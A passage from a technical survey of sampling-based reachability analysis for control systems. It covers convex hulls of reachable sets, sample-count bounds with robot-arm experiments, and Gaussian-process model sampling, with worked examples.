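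They then planned a 30-second path past obstacles for a simulated spacecraft. Its mass lay between 30 and 34 kg, and an unknown constant force of up to 0.005 newtons acted on it. The possible masses and forces fill a cylinder, which has sharp edges, so they rescaled the mass and enclosed the cylinder in a ball. The ball includes some impossible combinations, which makes the plan slightly more conservative. With 100 points spread over the ball's surface and a padding of 0.025, computing the plan took about 200 milliseconds on a laptop. For the same padding, the Lδ bound would have required 3,300 points and more than 25 seconds. The guarantee has no failure probability β because they placed the points deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

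### Disturbances that change from moment to moment

The mass and force in that example stay constant during a flight. A gusting wind is harder to sample because it can take a different value at every instant. Simulating two wind components over 16 time steps requires 32 numbers, and making the steps ten times shorter raises that to 320.

Random sampling also gets worse as the time steps shrink, because independent disturbances cancel out. Suppose dx/dt = w, where x starts at 0 and w can be anything between −1 and 1. After one second, x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but it reaches either end only if w stays at −1 or 1 the whole time. If we divide the second into 100 steps and draw w uniformly at each one, the final x is the average of the 100 draws. The largest final x in 1,000 samples is typically about 0.19 with 100 steps and 0.019 with 10,000.

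Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, calculate the extreme disturbances instead of waiting for random draws to produce them. They consider systems of the form

dx/dt = f(t, x) + g(t, x) w(t),

where w(t) can vary arbitrarily within a set W. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Exact Characterization of the Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, had treated the case in which the disturbance simply adds w to the dynamics.

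The Pontryagin maximum principle, a standard result of optimal control, gives conditions that a disturbance must satisfy to drive the final state as far as possible in a given direction d. These conditions involve a vector p(t), the adjoint, which measures how much a small push on the state at time t would move the final state in direction d. At each moment, the best disturbance is the point of W that lies farthest in the direction g(t, x)ᵀp. If W is a ball of radius r around zero, that point is r times the unit vector in this direction.

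The principle requires p to equal d at the end of the run, but the state is known at the start. Finding a trajectory that meets both conditions can take a lot of computation, and an optimizer may return a disturbance that is only locally optimal.

To find the whole hull, however, one needs the extreme states in all directions, and it doesn't matter which direction each trajectory belongs to. Lew and colleagues therefore choose p at the start, as a unit vector d⁰, and run both equations forward:

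dx/dt = f(t, x) + g(t, x) w,

dp/dt = −(∇f(t, x) + ∇g(t, x) w)ᵀ p, with p(0) = d⁰,

w(t) = the boundary point of W whose outward normal points along g(t, x)ᵀp.

Unit vectors are enough for p(0), because doubling p(0) doubles p at all times without changing its direction, so w and x stay the same. If the starting state is also uncertain, x(0) is the boundary point of the starting set whose outward normal is d⁰, so d⁰ determines both the starting state and the disturbance.

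Every extreme point of the hull is the end of an optimal trajectory, so it appears for some d⁰. The system could follow any trajectory that these equations produce, so none ends outside the reachable set. The hull of the end states over all unit vectors d⁰ therefore equals the hull of the reachable set. Some trajectories end inside the hull, but they don't change it.

The algorithm has three steps:

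1. Choose N starting directions spread over the unit sphere.
2. Integrate the equations once from each direction, up to time T.
3. At each time of interest, take the convex hull of the N states.

One run per direction covers all times up to T, because trajectories that are extreme at different times satisfy the same equations. In the example dx/dt = w, there are only two directions, and their trajectories reach −1 and 1 exactly.

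If every unit vector lies within δ of one of the chosen directions, the error at time t is at most (L_t + H_t)δ²/2. L_t is the Lipschitz constant of the map from starting directions to states at time t, and H_t is that of its derivative. The smoothness radius doesn't appear because the unit sphere has R = 1. The earlier theorem doesn't apply directly because the sphere has one dimension fewer than the state, so the map can't be a submersion. Lew and colleagues instead use the optimal-control equations to prove that the hull has a smooth boundary and that tangents of the sphere map to tangents of the hull.

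The time step no longer affects the number of samples, which depends on the sphere's dimension, n − 1. With two state variables, the user samples only an angle, but with twelve, reducing the error tenfold requires about 316,000 times as many directions. L_t and H_t can also become very large for a system whose trajectories separate quickly.

### A network under constant disturbance

Lew and colleagues returned to the two-state system with a neural-network controller and added a disturbance that could push both state variables at every moment. They replaced the square of starting states with an ellipse, and the network's ReLU activations with Softplus, a smooth approximation. A ReLU network's derivative jumps, so it has no finite H. The earlier experiment, which was part of the original puzzle, used a square and a ReLU network, so the quadratic theorems don't strictly cover it.

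The run lasted 4 seconds in steps of 0.25 seconds. Random sampling had to draw 34 numbers per trajectory, two for the start and 32 for the disturbance, whereas the new algorithm needed one angle. Lew and colleagues computed the hull from 1,000 evenly spaced angles. They then simulated trajectories with 100,000 random disturbances at each step, and every trajectory stayed inside the hull.

For the same number of samples, the new estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than hulls of random trajectories, and they took orders of magnitude less time to reach a given accuracy. Lew and colleagues used their own algorithm with 10,000 directions as the reference, which relies on the theorem and on accurate numerical integration. The advantage over random sampling is still real, because both methods produce reachable states and the random ones stayed far from the edge of the reachable set.

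ReachLP, the formal method from the earlier comparison, gave much larger sets and failed to show that the controller was stabilizing the system, even though it had an easier problem. Its boxes of starting states and disturbances fitted inside the ellipse and disc that the other methods used.

### Keeping a spacecraft's rotation within limits

The second application is a controller that turns a simulated spacecraft while an unknown torque of up to 0.01 acts on it. Each component of the spacecraft's angular velocity and of the control torque must stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The spacecraft has seven state variables, four for orientation and three for angular velocity, but the limits don't involve the orientation. Lew and colleagues could therefore compute the reachable set of the angular velocity alone, using directions on an ordinary sphere.

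The controller used 50 directions, planned 10 seconds ahead, and tightened the limits by the error bound. It replanned about 20 times per second. In 100 simulated runs with random starts and disturbances, it never broke a limit and always found a plan. With 95% confidence, fewer than 3% of such runs would fail.

Computing the reachable sets for one plan took 350 microseconds, compared with 150 for random sampling and 35 for a method that linearizes the motion and bounds the error with a Lipschitz constant. Random sampling greatly underestimated the sets. The linearization method produced sets so large that a controller using them would have rejected the plan as possibly unsafe.

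The padding is less certain than the theorem because Lew and colleagues estimated L_t and H_t from 100,000 samples. As with GoTube's sampled stretching, these estimates could be too low, which would make the padding too small. The spacing was also coarse, with δ about 0.5. If H_t equals L_t, the quadratic bound at that spacing is 0.25L_t, still half the linear bound. With four times as many directions, the quadratic bound would be a quarter of the linear one.

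### Corners

At a corner, the hull's error can again be proportional to δ. If the nearest samples on a square's two edges are each 0.1 from the corner, the line between them passes 0.07 from the corner, compared with a gap of 0.005 on the circle. Liu and colleagues point out that starting sets with corners, such as boxes, are very common in practice.

Rounding the corners satisfies the theorem's assumptions but may gain little. With L = 1, H = 0 and corners of radius 0.01, an error of 0.005 allows a spacing of δ = 0.01, twice what the Lδ bound allows. Lew and colleagues conjecture that the ball need only roll inside the input set, which would allow inward notches but not the outward corners of a box.

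A regular grid over the whole box avoids the problem if the derivative of f has a known Lipschitz constant H. The grid divides the box into cubes with sides of length s, with one simulation from each grid point. Any input x is a weighted average of the corners v_i of its cube. Averaging the outputs f(v_i) with the same weights approximates f(x) with an error of at most Hms²/8, because the first-order differences cancel. For a unit box with three inputs, H = 1 and an error of 0.01, this takes 512 simulations, compared with 658,503 to cover the same box under the Lδ bound with L = 1. The grid method works without a submersion or a smooth boundary, but it samples all m dimensions instead of m − 1.

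For disturbances that vary in time, W must be strictly convex with a smooth, curved boundary, like a ball or an ellipsoid. The starting set must be too, unless it is a single point. With a box, the most harmful disturbance jumps from one corner to another as p turns. Lew and colleagues replace a box whose sides run from −a_i to a_i with the rounded set

Σ |w_i/a_i|^λ ≤ 1, for some λ > 1,

which lies inside the box. Enlarging it by a factor of n^(1/λ) makes it contain the box. The two versions give hulls inside and outside the true one, and the gap closes as λ grows. For three disturbances, the enlargement is 12% at λ = 10 and 1.1% at λ = 100. In a six-second test on a simple car with box-shaped disturbances, the inner and outer hulls converged as expected.

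The proof has a gap, however. It relies on the rounded sets having strictly positive curvature everywhere, as the main theorem requires, but for λ above 2 they are flat at the centre of each face. With two disturbances, a₁ = a₂ = 1 and λ = 4, the boundary near (1, 0) follows w₁ ≈ 1 − w₂⁴/4, which has no curvature at that point. Turning the direction by 0.001 there moves the chosen point by 0.1, and turning it by a millionth moves it by 0.01. No finite Lipschitz constant covers such changes, so the quadratic bound may give no finite error. Adding a small multiple of w₁² + w₂² to the left-hand side of the formula would restore the curvature.

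### Fewer disturbances than states

The reduction to a sphere also requires g to be invertible, so there must be as many disturbances as state variables. Many machines don't satisfy this. For example, wind changes a drone's velocity directly, but its position only through the velocity. The vector gᵀp can then be zero even though p isn't, and when it is, the maximum principle doesn't determine the worst disturbance.

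Lew and colleagues add weak artificial disturbances of strength ε in the missing directions. The real disturbances remain available, so the hull of the enlarged system always contains the true hull. It extends at most Cε beyond the true hull, where the constant C depends on the system and the time, and the sampling error adds to this. They tested the method on the same car, with real disturbances acting on one position coordinate and the heading, and an artificial one on the other coordinate. The estimates tightened as ε decreased, but a very small ε can make the worst disturbance switch almost instantly, which requires a more careful numerical integrator.

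## How many samples no method can do without: stretching flows and a robot arm

The padded and quadratic bounds measure error relative to the convex hull of the reachable set, and the hull can contain states the system never reaches. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues asked how many samples it takes to estimate the reachable set itself, and whether a better method could use far fewer. They study systems of the form dx/dt = F(x) with n state variables, where only the starting state is uncertain. The user draws N starting states independently, runs the system from each until time T, and sees only the end states.

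Liu and colleagues need a lower bound p on the probability contained in every ball of radius η around a reachable point, so that a small missed probability implies a small distance. They derive p from three assumptions.

### The three assumptions

The starting set must have no thin parts. The reach of a closed set is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the set has only one nearest point in it. Liu and colleagues require the complement of the starting set, meaning everything outside it, to have a reach of at least some r₀ > 0. If the starting set is a strip 2 cm wide, the reach of the complement is 1 cm, because a point on the centre line is 1 cm from both sides and has two nearest points outside the strip. If the starting set has a spike, the reach is zero, because the sides come together at the tip. When the condition holds, every point of the starting set lies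 in a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set.

The sampling density must be at least ρ times the uniform density everywhere in the starting set, for some ρ between 0 and 1. To show what happens when this condition fails, Liu and colleagues sampled a disc of radius 1 with a density proportional to the a-th power of the distance from the edge. They stretched the disc with a linear system and fitted a Christoffel-type polynomial set to the end states. With a million samples, the average Hausdorff error was 0.007 for a = 0 (uniform sampling), 0.061 for a = 2 and 0.180 for a = 4. A ball of radius r at the edge has probability of order r^(a+2), so with a = 4, halving the error takes roughly 64 times as many samples.

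The third assumption is that F has a Lipschitz constant L, so the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(LT). The system dx/dt = x² has no such constant. A trajectory that starts at x = 3 goes to infinity at time 1/3, and by time 0.32 the flow has stretched small distances around x = 3 by a factor of 625.

### From missed probability to distance

Take a reachable point y and a start x that leads to it. Every start within s = e^(−LT)η of x ends within η of y. If s is at most r₀, a ball of radius s/2 fits inside both the starting set and the ball of radius s around x. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. The smaller ball then makes up a share (s/2R)ⁿ of the starting set's volume, so

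p ≥ ρ (e^(−LT) η / 2R)ⁿ.

Suppose LT = 1, R = 1, ρ = 1 and η = 0.1. With two state variables, p is at least 0.034%, so an estimate that misses less than 0.034% of the probability comes within 0.1 of every reachable point. A guarantee of ε = 1% ensures only that the estimate comes within about 0.54 of every reachable point, provided r₀ is at least 0.2. With eight state variables, p could be as low as 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

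This lets a user turn a holdout test into a bound on how far reachable points lie from a finished set. If a set in the plane contains all of 8,853 fresh end states, then with 95% confidence its missed probability is below 0.034%, and so every reachable point lies within 0.1 of the set. With eight state variables, the same test would take about 230 trillion trajectories.

### A sufficient number of samples

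Liu and colleagues instead bound N directly, for any estimate that contains the sampled end states. They reuse the covering argument used for the padded hull, but with balls of radius η/2 that cover the whole reachable set. The number of balls, K, is at most (8e^(LT)R/η)ⁿ, and by the formula for p, a sampled end state lands in any given ball with probability at least q = ρ(e^(−LT)η/4R)ⁿ. If every ball contains a sampled end state, every reachable point lies within η of a sampled end state.

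To keep the failure probability at or below β, it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/ρ) (4e^(LT)R/η)ⁿ ln(K/β).

In the plane, with β = 0.05, the first two factors multiply to 11,822 and K is at most 47,290, so N is about 163,000. If the starting set is a square of the same area, a regular grid of 1,225 starting points achieves the same accuracy with certainty. The guarantee for random sampling requires more points partly because random samples leave uneven gaps, and partly because the proof uses cautious estimates of K and q.

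The theorem bounds how far a reachable point can be from the estimate, but not how far the estimate can extend beyond the reachable set. An estimate that contains the whole state space would satisfy it. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two errors, so each shape needs a second bound:

- The sampled end states on their own have no outer error, because all of them are reachable.
- A union of balls of radius h around them extends at most h too far. In the disc experiment, uniform sampling with h = 0.05 gave an error that levelled off near 0.05, and more samples didn't reduce it.
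- A convex hull can extend as far as the deepest hole or bend that it fills.
- For a Christoffel polynomial set, Liu and colleagues define the outer error but don't bound it.

The simplest choice for a safety check is a ball of radius η around each sampled end state. With probability at least 1 − β, the union of these balls contains every reachable state and extends at most η beyond the reachable set.

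### Two systems that produce the same samples

To show that no estimate can avoid the exponential growth, Liu and colleagues construct two systems that are hard to tell apart. Each starting set is a ball with a small hole of radius h. The hole is slightly left of centre in one system and slightly right of centre in the other, so the two holes don't overlap. The outer ball is just large enough that each starting set has the volume of a ball of radius R. Both systems follow dx/dt = Lx, which multiplies every distance by e^(LT) over time T.

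Let h be slightly more than 2e^(−LT)η. Each hole then has a radius slightly above 2η at time T. The centre of the left hole is reachable in the second system, but it is more than 2η from every reachable state of the first. No estimate can lie within η of both reachable sets, because the two sets would then lie within 2η of each other.

A sample distinguishes the systems only if it starts where the other system has its hole, which happens with probability (h/R)ⁿ. With probability (1 − (h/R)ⁿ)ᴺ, none of the samples does. Those samples are equally likely under both systems, and any method must return the same estimate for both, which is wrong for at least one. For one of the systems, the method therefore fails with probability at least

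½ (1 − (h/R)ⁿ)ᴺ.

This exceeds β whenever

N < ½ (e^(LT)R/2η)ⁿ ln(1/(2β)).

In the plane example, h is 0.074 and each sample has a 0.54% chance of revealing the difference. The formula gives 213 samples. Without the cautious inequality in its last step, the same argument gives about 424. With eight state variables, the formula gives 1.3 billion.

In the plane example, both starting sets satisfy the assumptions if r₀ is between about 0.105 and 0.25. A small hole doesn't violate them, because a ball of radius r₀ inside the starting set can still touch each point of the hole's edge.

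A cautious user could fill in both holes. The estimate would then contain every reachable state, but also a state more than 2η from any reachable one. The lower bound therefore applies to estimates that must avoid both missing reachable states and including states far from them. A user who only wants to avoid missing reachable states can use fewer samples by accepting a set that is too large.

### Corners and contraction

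The July assumptions exclude a box, because a point near a corner can be equally close to two faces. In October, Liu and colleagues replaced the condition on reach with a requirement that every small ball centred in the starting set have at least a fraction κ of its volume inside the set. For a square, κ is 1/4, because a quarter of a small disc centred at a corner lies inside the square. For a box in n dimensions, κ is 2⁻ⁿ, the same fraction that the July proof derived from positive reach, so the number of samples that suffices for a box is the same as in the July theorem.

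The new lower bound uses two starting sets that each have one pointed tip, on opposite sides of a common body. A sample reveals which system produced it only if it starts in a tip, and a sharper tip holds less probability. The bound becomes

N < (1/(2ρκ)) (e^(LT)R/2η)ⁿ ln(1/(2β)).

Unlike the July version, it includes ρ, so if some region receives only a hundredth of the uniform density, the bound rises a hundredfold. For κ = 2⁻ⁿ and ρ = 1, the worked example gives these counts:

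| State variables | July lower bound | October lower bound | Sufficient number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 851 | 163,000 |
| 4 | 39,000 | 629,000 | 3.4 billion |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 464 million | 58 trillion |
| 8 | 1.3 billion | 343 billion | 9 × 10¹⁷ |

The July paper describes its upper and lower bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but their ratio also contains 2^(3n+1), where n is the number of state variables. This factor is 128 for two state variables and 34 million for eight. The October version reduces it to 2 × 4ⁿ, which is 32 for two and about 131,000 for eight. Both bounds grow exponentially, but with eight state variables they leave the required number of samples uncertain by a factor of more than two million.

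The bounds are more informative in the plane. Liu and colleagues simulated triangles with 10,000 samples and took the error that 95% of trials stayed below. The upper bound was 3.2 to 4.4 times this error, and the error was 2.8 to 3.9 times the lower bound. Corners increased the error but didn't change how fast it fell, which was roughly as N^(−1/2) for the disc, the square and all the triangles. With 100,000 samples, a triangle with a 7.5° tip had only 1.7 times the disc's error. A cusp, whose sides become parallel at the tip, has no positive κ, and its error fell more slowly, as N^(−0.34).

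The October paper also replaces L with a constant μ that limits how fast trajectories can move apart and is negative if they approach each other. One test system rotates the plane while shrinking it, with L = 4.12 and μ = −1. The factor e^(LT) would allow the error to grow about 3,800-fold by time 2, but the error fell to 13% of its initial value, as μ predicts. For a square and a required error of 0.03, the number of samples needed fell from about 30,000 at time 0 to about 100 at time 2.75.

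Contraction helps less if the starting set has separate pieces. With nine small squares far apart, the number of samples needed stopped falling for a while at 45. By then one sample could cover a whole square, but each square still needed its own sample, and hitting all nine with 95% probability takes about 44 random draws.

### The stretching flow

The July experiments begin with the system dx/dt = x, dy/dt = 0, which stretches the plane in one direction. Liu and colleagues used three starting sets of equal area: a disc with r₀ = 1, a triangle with rounded corners and r₀ = 0.309, and an equilateral triangle with sharp corners and r₀ = 0. At time 1, LT and R have the same values as in the worked example. The researchers took the convex hull of 300 to 300,000 end states and repeated each test 50 times.

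The error grew with time and shrank with more samples. It was generally largest for the sharp triangle and smallest for the disc. These trends fit the theory, but the experiment doesn't test the lower bound. The starting sets are convex, and a linear flow keeps them convex, so the hull has no holes to fill. Aamari, Aaron and Levrard report in *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) that for a smooth convex set in the plane, the hull's error falls as N^(−2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. That is faster than the N^(−1/2) in Liu and colleagues' bounds.

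This flow requires fewer samples than the worst case because it stretches only one of the two directions, so area grows by a factor of e^T instead of e^(2T). Liu and colleagues' rough estimate for individual systems puts the number of samples on the order of e^T(R/η)², which is 272 in the worked example. It would be 739 if the flow stretched both directions equally. Both numbers omit logarithmic and constant factors.

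### Robot arms with two, three and four links

The second experiment uses simulated robot arms that move in a vertical plane. Each joint has an angle and an angular velocity, so arms with two, three and four links have four, six and eight state variables. The set of initial states is a box with slightly rounded corners, in which each variable is within 0.1 of zero. A weak controller makes the arm follow a smooth reference motion for one second. The estimate is the convex hull of the end states.

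Liu and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the Hausdorff error against the logarithm of N and fitted a straight line. A slope of −0.25 means the error falls as N^(−0.25), so halving it takes 16 times as many simulations. They compared uniform sampling with adversarial sampling, which moves some starting points towards the edge of the reachable set.

| State variables | Slope, uniform | Slope, adversarial | Factor in N to halve the error, uniform | Factor in N to halve the error, adversarial |
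|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.281 | −0.354 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | −0.209 | −0.270 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | −0.166 | −0.222 | 65 | 23 |

The published comparisons of the two sampling methods imply that increasing the number of uniform samples from one to 3,000 reduced the error from about 0.35 to 0.04 for the smallest arm, but only from about 0.46 to 0.12 for the largest. At the fitted rate, reducing the largest arm's error from 0.12 to 0.012 would take about a million times as many uniform samples, or three billion simulations.

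The table only partly supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Adversarial sampling made the slope steeper for every arm, so it also improved the exponent over the tested range. But its slopes still flattened as state variables were added, and with eight variables it did about as well as uniform sampling with six.

All the slopes are steeper than the worst-case rate of −1/n, which is −0.25, −0.167 and −0.125 for n = 4, 6 and 8. This is possible because the arms need not be among the hardest systems. The fits also include very small samples. In eight dimensions, the hull of fewer than nine points has no volume, so the slopes mix the early stage, in which the hull first forms, with the later stage, in which it improves.

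The slopes also depend on how the error is measured. In the October paper, Liu and colleagues kept the box's sharp corners and measured only how far reachable states lay outside the hull. The slopes for uniform sampling were then −0.333, −0.253 and −0.216. The 95% interval for the smallest arm, −0.342 to −0.324, excludes the July value of −0.281. In both sets of results the error falls more slowly for larger arms, but neither set establishes a precise rate.

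The July theory also doesn't fully cover the arms, because it applies only to autonomous systems, whose rule of motion doesn't change with time, and the reference motion makes the arms' rule time-dependent. The October paper extends the upper bound to such systems if the user has a Lipschitz constant for the map from starting states to end states, but Liu and colleagues did not certify one for the arms. Neither paper covers a system whose operator may choose any control signal, because the probability of reaching a region then depends on how the signals are drawn.

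### Why smooth sets need fewer samples

The July lower bound depends on holes so small that few samples land where the systems differ. The quadratic hull bound of Lew and colleagues requires that a ball of fixed radius can roll along both sides of the boundary. A ball of radius 0.1 doesn't fit in a hole of radius 0.074, so this condition excludes the two systems in the worked example.

If the boundary is smooth on both sides, a user can estimate even a nonconvex set with fewer samples. The user removes every open ball of the chosen radius that contains no sample and keeps what remains. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) credits Rodríguez Casal with proving in 2007 that the Hausdorff error then falls as N^(−2/(n+1)). Making the error ten times smaller takes about 32 times as many samples in the plane, instead of 100, and about 32,000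 times as many with eight state variables, instead of 100 million. Aamari and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of estimation hopeless for high-dimensional data.

The July argument doesn't apply to the convex hull either, but for a different reason. The two holes are inside the ball, so the two reachable sets have the same hull, and a user who only wants the hull doesn't need to tell them apart. The quadratic bound for hulls is therefore compatible with the slower rate for the sets themselves.

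Corners remove this advantage. In the October construction, cutting off a tip changes the hull by a distance at least 71% as large as the change in the set, so hulls also have an exponential lower bound, with a slightly smaller base. Aamari and colleagues report that with corners, the error in estimating even a convex set can't shrink faster than about N^(−1/n) in the worst case.

### Choosing the samples or using the equations

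The lower bounds apply to independent samples, so they don't cover a grid or an adversarial search. But choosing the starts can't remove the exponential growth if the estimate is just the set of end states. The flow dx/dt = Lx multiplies the starting set's volume by e^(nLT), and N balls of radius η can't cover more than N times the volume of one ball. The user therefore needs at least (e^(LT)R/η)ⁿ end states, however well the starts are chosen. In the worked example, that is 739 with two state variables and 298 billion with eight.

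A user who knows the starting set and the equations can need far fewer samples. For dx/dt = Lx, multiplying the starting set by e^(LT) gives the exact reachable set without any simulation. The lower bounds don't rule this out because they assume that the estimate depends only on the end states. The two hard systems have the same equations, so knowing the equations without the starting set wouldn't help. But in a safety analysis the engineer usually specifies the starting set, so this assumption significantly limits what the lower bounds prove.

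Lew and colleagues' method for time-varying disturbances uses both kinds of knowledge, but the number of directions it has to sample still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

A related lower bound applies when the user knows the set of uncertain inputs but can only simulate the system. Finding a drone's greatest possible height, for example, means maximizing an unknown function of d uncertain quantities. N simulations leave an untested region with a radius of about N^(−1/d), and a function with a known Lipschitz constant can have a peak there. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) proves that the worst-case error therefore can't shrink faster than N^(−1/d), even if the user chooses each simulation based on the earlier ones. Purely random search comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) notes that the functions used to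 prove this bound are often almost constant apart from a spike, and describes them as having limited practical relevance.

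## A car and a pendulum with learned dynamics: sampling whole models

Most of the methods so far assume that the user can simulate or observe the real system as often as necessary. If the law of motion is partly unknown, a simulation only shows how the system would move under one candidate law. The user can then sample many candidate laws and simulate each one, but needs to know how many to sample before one is close to the real law.

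Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues answered this question in May 2025 for systems of the form

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + E[g(x_k, u_k) + w_k],

where x_k is the state at step k and u_k is the control input. The function f is the known part of the dynamics, g is the unknown part and w_k is noise. The matrix E determines which state variables g and the noise affect. In their car example, g describes how the car's position and heading change, depending on its current heading and steering angle.

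### A probability distribution over functions

The candidates come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. At any finite list of inputs, the values of a function drawn from it have a joint normal distribution. A mean function gives the expected value at each input, and a kernel k(z, z′) gives the covariance between the values at z and z′. Here an input z combines a state and a control. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

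k(z, z′) = s² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

It makes values at nearby inputs almost equal and values at distant inputs almost independent. The length scale ℓ determines how close inputs must be to count as nearby.

Measurements turn this prior distribution into a posterior one. For measured values Y at inputs Z, with noise variance λ² and a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance at z are

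μ(z) = k(z, Z)(K + λ²I)⁻¹Y,

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λ²I)⁻¹k(Z, z),

where K holds the covariances between the measured inputs. Suppose s = ℓ = 1 and a single exact measurement gives g(0) = 2. At z = 0.5, the posterior mean is 1.76 and the standard deviation is 0.47. At z = 3, the measurement is almost no help, so the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is close to 1.

This standard deviation expresses uncertainty about the model. Unlike noise, it shrinks with more measurements. The true g, like the drone's unknown mass, stays the same for the whole run.

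### Treating each step separately

With high probability, the true function lies everywhere within a band that extends a certain number of posterior standard deviations on either side of the mean. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* uses this band to enclose the state after each step in an ellipsoid. It assumes the worst value in the band at every step, even if no single function could produce all of those values. This is the same mistake as letting the unknown factor in the opening example change between steps.

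Suppose that at each step the band allows an error of w and the dynamics can stretch distances by a factor of 1.2. The enclosure's radius is then w(1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + …), which reaches 59w after 14 steps and about 54,600w after 51. According to *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025), accumulating linearization errors can also make such ellipsoids grow exponentially.

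Some controllers make the opposite mistake and treat the model's errors at successive steps as independent random numbers. If g is off by the same unknown amount at every step, with standard deviation s, the total error after 31 steps has standard deviation 31s. Assuming independence gives only 5.6s, because independent errors partly cancel out.

*Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches with sampled models on a pendulum over 31 steps. It approximated the true range of trajectories with 200,000 sampled models. The independence method gave sets far too small, and the ellipsoids were far too large. The convex hulls of only 20 sampled trajectories came close to the true range.

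Those hulls could still leave out the real trajectory. The 2024 paper's theorem applies to the sampled functions' values at a finite set of inputs. As N grows without limit, the probability that at least one sampled function comes arbitrarily close to the true values at those inputs reaches the confidence level of the band. The theorem gives no bound for 20 samples or any other finite number, and Prajapat and colleagues left safety guarantees for finitely many samples to future work.

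A scenario bound would give a finite number. However, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a bound limits only the share of models in a distribution that violate a constraint, and the real system's dynamics could be one of the violating models.

### The chance that one draw is close

The 2025 theorem therefore concerns the probability that a single sampled function lies within a tolerance τ of the true function g at every input in a bounded region. This probability depends on how well g suits the kernel.

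Each kernel has an associated function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of the weighted sums Σ c_i k(·, z_i) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is ΣΣ c_i c_j k(z_i, z_j). The norm is large for functions that are large or change quickly. With s = ℓ = 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 has a norm of at least 1.5 if it does so over a distance of 2, and at least 20 if the distance is 0.1. The theorem assumes that the true g belongs to this space and that the user knows a bound B on its norm.

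The other ingredient is the small-ball exponent φ(τ). It is defined by

P(|g₀(z)| < τ for all z) = e^(−φ(τ)),

where g₀ is a random draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero. Since a random function rarely stays within a very narrow band, φ grows as τ shrinks.

For any function h in the kernel's space, with norm ‖h‖,

P(|g₀(z) − h(z)| < τ for all z) ≥ e^(−‖h‖²/2) × e^(−φ(τ)).

This inequality follows from a density formula in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (2008). Shifting the process by h multiplies the probability density at each g₀ by e^(U − ‖h‖²/2), where U is a normal random variable with mean zero that changes sign when g₀ does. A function stays within the band around zero exactly when its negative does, so we can pair each g₀ with −g₀. The average of e^U and e^(−U) is at least 1, so the shift multiplies the probability of staying within the band by at least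 e^(−‖h‖²/2).

Lemma 1 of the 2025 paper omits the square on the norm, although the proof uses the squared norm. A case with a single input shows that the square is necessary. If g₀ is a standard normal variable, h = 2 and τ = 0.1, the true probability is 1.09%. The lower bound is 1.08% with the square but 2.9% without it, which exceeds the true probability. *Convergence Rates for Kernel Regression in Infinite Dimensional Spaces* (2016) also states the inequality with the square.

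To use the measurements, the theorem draws functions from the posterior and applies the inequality to the difference between the true g and the posterior mean. The norm now belongs to the posterior kernel, and its square is

‖h‖² + (1/λ²) Σ h(z_i)²,

where ‖h‖ is the prior norm and the sum runs over the measured inputs. Let C be an upper bound on half this squared norm for h = g − μ, calculated from the data and B. A single draw then lies within τ of the true function everywhere with probability at least

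p = e^(−(C + φ(τ))),

where φ now refers to the posterior draws' deviation from their mean. Additional measurements never raise this φ, because they concentrate the draws around the mean.

With exact measurements, C can be as low as (B² − ‖μ‖²)/2, so data can compensate for a large norm. If the function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.1 is measured at both ends of the fall, the posterior mean has a squared norm of 401. Without these measurements, the factor e^(−B²/2) would be below 10⁻⁸⁷. With them and B = 21, C is 20 and the factor is about two in a billion. If the user could justify B = 20.1, C would be about 1.5.

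### From one draw to N

If each independent draw is close with probability at least p, all N draws miss with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ. Random measurement noise can also make the calculated C too small. The theorem allows a total failure probability δ and assigns half of it to each risk, so β = δ/2 for the draw of models. The required number is

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p).

If the measurement noise has a known limit, C always holds and the draw can use the whole of δ.

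For δ = 1%, the formula gives these counts:

| C + φ(τ) | Chance p per draw | N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 37 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 784 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | about 117,000 |
| 15 | 3 in 10 million | 17 million |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 2.6 billion |

If g has several outputs, with a separate Gaussian process for each, a single sampled model must be close in all of them at once. The probabilities of being close in each output multiply, so their exponents add. With three outputs at 10% each, the combined probability is 0.1%, which raises the number of samples needed at β = 0.001 from 66 to 6,905.

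The growth in N as τ shrinks depends on the kernel and on d, the number of inputs of g. In these formulas, c is an unspecified constant:

- For the squared exponential kernel, N grows at most like (1/τ) raised to the power c(ln(1/τ))ᵈ.
- For a Matérn kernel, whose draws have a limited smoothness ν, N grows at most like exp(c(1/τ)^(d/ν)).

With ν = d, halving τ squares the Matérn bound. The squared exponential bound grows more slowly, but faster than any fixed power of 1/τ. With d = 2, if c were 1, the squared exponential bound would rise from about 200,000 at τ = 0.1 to more than 10⁴² at τ = 0.01. State variables that don't enter g don't add to d, so separating out the known physics can reduce the sample count considerably.

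### A tube around every sampled model

Suppose one sampled function is within τ of the true one. If the user starts both models in the same state and applies the same controls, the distance D_k between their states satisfies

D_{k+1} ≤ L D_k + ‖E‖(τ + w̄),

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics and w̄ is the largest possible noise. After k steps, the distance is therefore at most

r_k = ‖E‖(τ + w̄)(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

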